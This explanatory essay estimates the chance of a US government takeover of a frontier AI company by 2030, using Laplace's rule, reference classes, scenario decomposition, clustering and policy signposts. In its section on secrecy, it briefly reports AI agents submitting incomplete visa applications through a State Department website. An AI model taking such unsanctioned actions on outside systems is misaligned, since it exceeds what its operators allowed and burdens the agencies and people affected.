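Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. It starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Each year without the event makes the high probabilities less plausible. After n such years, the chance of getting through the next year without the event is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these fractions for the next m years gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one event in that time is m/(n + m + 1).

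OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by December 2026 there had been about four years of frontier AI without a takeover. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of four more years without one is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9, or 5/9, which leaves a 44% chance of a takeover by the end of 2030. A forecaster who instead starts counting at the Supreme Court's steel ruling in 1952 has 74 years without a seizure, and the same rule gives a chance of 4/79, or 5%.

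The 44% is less informative than it looks, because the rule gives a little under half whenever a forecast covers as many years as the record behind it. It would give the same 44% to a merger of all five frontier AI companies, or to anything else that has not happened since ChatGPT came out. The starting assumption also implies a 50% chance of a takeover in the first year, which hardly anyone would have accepted in 2022. Starting at 2% a year instead is equivalent to having already seen 48 years without a takeover. After four more such years, the rule would give a probability of 4/57, or 7%, over the next four years.

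The 5% has a different weakness: it assumes there have been no takeovers since 1952, which is true only under a narrow definition. In 2008 and 2009 the government acquired majority stakes in AIG and General Motors. If the forecaster counts the financial crisis as one event in 74 years, an extended version of the rule gives about 10% for the next four years. She can exclude the rescues because the companies needed the money, but then her forecast would also have to exclude a rescue of OpenAI. Both figures also cover a takeover of any American company. The chance of a takeover of a frontier AI company is lower, unless those companies are now by far the most likely targets.

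### The choice of reference class

Another forecaster might count wars instead of years. The United States seized companies in all three of its major mobilizations since 1917, for the two world wars and Korea. If an event happened in s of n past cases, Laplace's rule puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For three out of three, that is 80%. If she thinks there is a 3% chance of another such mobilization by the end of 2030 (an invented figure), this route adds only about 2.4 percentage points to her forecast.

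Another estimate comes from the 35 innovations that IAPS collected for its workshop. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* notes one participant's observation that none of them involved nationalizing a company midway. With no cases in 35, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/37 chance, or about 3%, that the next innovation would.

| Reference class | Record | What the result estimates | Result |
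|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI since late 2022 | None in 4 years | A takeover in the next four years | 44% |
| Companies since 1952, without rescues | None in 74 years | Same | 5% |
| Companies since 1952, with rescues | One crisis in 74 years | Same | 10% |
| Major mobilizations since 1917 | 3 of 3 | A seizure of some company, if there is another mobilization | 80% |
| IAPS's innovations | None of 35 | Nationalization midway through the next one | 3% |

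Combining the classes leaves the same problem, because the forecaster still has to choose the weights. If she gives a tenth of the weight to the 44% and the rest to the 5%, she gets 9%. With equal weights, she gets 25%.

She can still give reasons for her choice. IAPS treated a shared feature as relevant only if it could plausibly correlate with the outcome. By that test, "involves AI" is a weak feature, because four years of AI history contain almost no information about what causes takeovers. "The government urgently needs something that the company cannot or will not supply" is a better one, since it was present in most of the wartime seizures. With that feature, she can also use a different method, which is to estimate how often such a situation will arise and how officials would respond.

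### Building an estimate from its parts

Breaking a question into smaller ones can make forecasts more accurate. The inputs in this example are invented, and only the method matters.

Suppose a major trigger, such as a confirmed theft of a frontier model or a destructive attack by AI agents, has a 25% chance of happening each year. Suppose also that a trigger leads to government control of a frontier AI company 15% of the time, and that control comes in 1% of the years without a trigger. The yearly chance of government control is then 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Over four years, the chance is 1 − 0.955^4, or about 17%.

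The table changes one input at a time, then all three together.

| Inputs | Yearly hazard | Four-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5% | 17% |
| Trigger in 10% of years | 2.4% | 9% |
| Trigger in 50% of years | 8.0% | 28% |
| Trigger leads to control 5% of the time | 2.0% | 8% |
| Trigger leads to control 40% of the time | 10.8% | 37% |
| Control in 0.1% of years without a trigger | 3.8% | 14% |
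| Control in 3% of years without a trigger | 6.0% | 22% |
| All three low | 0.6% | 2% |
| All three high | 21.5% | 62% |

All of these inputs are defensible, and together they produce almost as wide a range as the published forecasts. The result depends most on how officials respond to a trigger, and the evidence about that is poor. Arguably, there were three triggers in 2026: the Fable 5 jailbreak, the Hugging Face break-in and the "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. None led to a takeover, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance that the next one will. If only something far worse counts as a major trigger, there have been none, and the rule gives 50%, its default when there is no data.

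The definition of a trigger has to be the same when estimating how often triggers happen and how often they lead to control. Mild incidents might happen in 75% of years and lead to control 5% of the time, while disasters might happen in 7.5% of years and lead to control half the time. Each then adds a 3.75% chance of control per year. But a forecaster who thinks of mild incidents when she estimates the frequency, and of disasters when she estimates the response, will multiply 75% by 50% and get 37.5%, ten times the correct figure for either. This mistake is easy to make after a year with many mild incidents.

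### Why crises cluster

The four-year figure of 17% assumes that the hazard is the same every year and that the years are independent. Neither assumption is realistic. For example, a war over Taiwan could, within weeks, cut off the supply of advanced chips, lower AI share prices and give China a reason to attack American data centres. The calculation above would treat these as unrelated events.

Suppose instead that the next four years have an 85% chance of being calm, with a hazard of 1% a year, and a 15% chance of being a crisis, with a hazard of 24% a year. The average hazard in the first year is still 4.5%, but the four-year chance of a takeover is about 4% in calm times and 67% in a crisis, which averages to 13% instead of 17%. The total is lower because most of the risk is in the crisis scenario, where a takeover in one year rules out a first takeover of the same company in later years.

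Clustering matters more for how quickly a forecaster changes her forecast. If she sees the crisis begin, she should raise it from 13% to about 67% at once. If four years pass without a takeover, calm times become the more likely explanation, and her hazard for the fifth year falls to about 2.3%. If she had assumed a constant hazard, her annual figure would have stayed at 4.5% in both cases.

Takeovers of different companies would probably cluster too. In September 2025, traders on one Manifold market put the chance of hard nationalization at between 19% and 39% for each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and "other" developers. The chance of at least one takeover would be 80% if those events were independent, and 39% if the less likely ones happened only when the most likely one did. The traders put it at 47%, so either they expected the government to take over several companies together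 or, with only nine of them, nobody had checked that the estimates were consistent.

### Vague definitions

Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of an unmistakable takeover and a 40% chance of an arguable one, such as a months-long veto over releases. If the person who settles the question would count the arguable case half the time, the forecast should be 25%, and 20 of those 25 percentage points depend on how that person reads the rules.

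Careful preparation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even in the IAPS workshop, several participants overlooked the condition in the question about military control, so their early answers were invalid. One participant's combined estimates for the five kinds of government-led project should have matched the same participant's overall estimate, but differed from it by eight points.

### One president's choices

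The hazard also depends heavily on what the president wants, and reference classes help little in predicting that. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with President Trump. In June 2026 the president named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates for government stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In November he said of a stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it" (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026).

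Trump's preference for existing laws over new AI rules suggests that in an emergency he would be more likely to use an old power, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA), than to ask Congress for a new one. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested these tools on frontier models, so a court fight would probably follow.

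Any forecast that runs past January 2029 also has to account for a president who hasn't been elected yet. Suppose the annual chance of a takeover is 3% under Trump and equally likely to be 1% or 10% under his successor. The chance of a takeover between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 is then about 16%, and more than 60% of that comes from the last two years. Participants in the IAPS workshop, whose question ran to 2035, had to allow for both the 2028 and 2032 elections.

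### Secrecy

Forecasters usually learn about government decisions late. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but the public saw the licensing records only on 19 November, when a House committee chairman released them. Companies can also be slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and as of mid-October the case had only recently become public.

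Because the government could take control in secret, a lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that it hasn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that officials already secretly direct some company's most advanced research, and a 50% chance that such an arrangement would have leaked by now. Having heard nothing, she should lower her 5% to about 2.6%. A public forecasting question could also resolve "no" while the event it describes was under way.

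More information may come out in 2027. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked after the midterms that his party would need to "plant new forests" for all its subpoenas. If a subpoena reveals an old arrangement, forecasters should treat it as evidence about the level of government control, not as a sign that control is suddenly rising.

### Thin markets

In June 2026 the Kalshi contract on "operational control" of an AI company traded at 40 cents, but traders had little to gain from reading its rules carefully and correcting the price. A trader who thought the true chance was 10% could have bought the opposite side for about 60 cents, with an expected payout of 90 cents. Even if she had taken the opposite side of all 419 contracts traded, her expected profit would have been about $126, and she might have waited until 2030 for it.

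Averaging the estimates of a small group has a similar weakness. If one of eleven people changes a forecast from 10% to 80%, the average rises by more than six points. Discussion may not reduce uncertainty much either. In IAPS's workshop, the average width of participants' 90% intervals went from 48.9 points at the start to 50.1 at the end. The intervals of the two participants with the lowest final forecasts widened much more, from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%.

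### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of nationalization can affect whether it happens. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that overconfident claims about a US government project could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", for instance by leading other countries to start their own. Those projects would then be the best argument for an American one. Officials who read that a takeover is likely might also plan for it, which would make it quicker to carry out.

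Companies that expected a takeover would tend to act to make it less likely. If OpenAI's board believed a takeover had a 40% chance of happening, it could tighten security, give officials earlier access to models or offer the government shares. Each of these steps would remove a reason for a takeover.

A careful forecaster can allow for this by looking for a number that would still be right after everyone had read it. Suppose companies react so strongly that the true chance is 30% minus half of whatever she publishes. If she publishes 30%, the chance falls to 15% and she is wrong. If she publishes 20%, the chance is 20%. Now suppose officials' reactions dominate and the true chance is 10% plus half the published figure. The number that stays right is again 20%, twice what the chance would be if she published nothing. Nobody knows how large these effects are. They are surely close to zero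 for a play-money market with nine traders, but they could be large for an estimate from an intelligence agency or the president's task force.

This also makes forecasts harder to judge afterwards. If a warning led companies to protect their models, and that prevented a takeover, the warning would look like a false alarm.

### How well people forecast rare political events

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predict better than subject experts over periods of about a year. Evidence about longer periods is scarce. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites two studies suggesting that the Delphi method can be accurate over decades, and one study of individual forecasters over long periods. The IDEA protocol that IAPS used is too new for anyone to have tested its long-term accuracy.

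Philip Tetlock and colleagues' 2023 study of individual forecasters is the most relevant to predicting rare political events. They examined judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise helps with only some rare events. Both subjects change slowly, whereas a government could take over an AI company within days of a shock, so the study is a poor guide to this case. This research also gives little reason to prefer either the policy experts or the professional forecasters in IAPS's workshop.

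Outcomes will not soon show which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 17%, and it does not happen. That result was only 1.14 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second (95% divided by 83%). The evidence would favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 only after 23 such questions, all independent and all resolved as no. Questions about five AI companies under one president are far from independent, so they provide much less evidence than five independent questions would.

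### Signs that should move an estimate

A forecaster should update on new evidence according to how much more likely that evidence is if a takeover is coming than if it is not. Suppose she puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she sees evidence that is four times as likely if a takeover is coming, her odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. If the evidence is equally likely either way, her estimate should not change. Most political remarks are nearly as likely either way, including those that briefly more than tripled the odds of a federal stake in OpenAI in June 2026.

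Time passing without a takeover is also evidence. On the invented inputs above, a forecaster who gives a takeover a 17% chance over four years should lower that to 13% for the remaining three years if none happens in the first.

| Sign | When to look | Effect on the chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The DPA's main powers lapse | 11 December 2026 | Slightly down, until Congress renews them |
| A compulsory DPA order to a frontier AI company | Any time the powers are in force | Up |
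| The government gets voting shares or a veto in one | Any time | Up, but hardly at all for a passive stake |
| Compulsory clearances for commercial AI researchers | The defence bill, then the new Congress from 3 January 2027 | Up |
| A frontier AI company cannot raise money | Funding rounds, and Anthropic's accounts for 2026, probably by the end of March 2027 | Up, if private buyers stay away |
| The Super Intelligence Force reports | About 1 February 2027 | Up or down, depending on the powers it recommends |

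**DPA orders.** The stopgap funding law keeps the Defense Production Act in force until 11 December, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A lapse would remove the quickest way to compel a company to supply a model, but perhaps only for weeks, as in 2025. A compulsory order to a frontier AI company would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that officials were willing to carry out the threat they dropped in February 2026. A court ruling in their favour would make the next order easier. Headlines about the act can mislead, because presidents use it for many other things. In the autumn, Trump used its funding title to support oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Companies can decline that kind of funding, so it should not change a forecast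 about compulsion.

Tech Times reported that OpenAI proposed donating company shares to a public fund and that Anthropic stayed out of it. If OpenAI gives away 5% without votes, forecasters will learn little about what officials could do to an unwilling company. Votes, a veto or the right to appoint directors would matter more to the forecast, because officials could use them in a later dispute without new legal authority. A stake in a company that had first refused would matter most. Arrangements that only bring in money should count for very little. For example, since January 2026 the government has required a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, but this gives it no say over Nvidia's decisions. New stakes may become harder to arrange, since Democrats have pledged close oversight of the Pentagon's investments, according to Legal 500.

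If the government required security clearances for everyone who trains a company's commercial models, officials could decide whom the company employs on its most important work. That would be a large part of comprehensive control, and foreign researchers might have to leave. The requirement could pass almost unnoticed in a defence bill, as the 1916 railroad clause did. In late November lawmakers were negotiating over chip export rules to attach to this year's bill, according to Lau and colleagues, so a clause about AI staff could fit there too. If this year's bill fails, Democrats will write the next one, because they take control of the committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

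A government rescue would become more likely if a leading AI company failed to close a funding round, missed a payment to a cloud provider or asked for federal loan guarantees. If Microsoft or Amazon then offered to buy the company, the estimated probability should fall most of the way back. A lower valuation alone is not enough to raise the estimate, as OpenAI's smaller funding round in November showed.

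Under its charter, the Super Intelligence Force is to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It is also to consider the costs of excessive regulation. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has called the government "the cop on the beat", but has also pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks.

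Barring surprises, the task force will therefore most likely recommend mandatory reporting, which should barely change the estimated chance of a takeover. Mandatory reporting would be a general rule, though it would give officials earlier warning and perhaps more occasions to act. If the task force proposes only voluntary measures, the estimate should fall a little. If it proposes powers over a single company, such as halting its training runs, removing its executives or taking possession of its models, the estimate should rise sharply. President Trump would find it awkward to veto a proposal from his own task force, and Congress would have fewer reasons to delay. By 1 December Democrats had 56 Senate seats, which left them four votes short of ending a filibuster. Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author.
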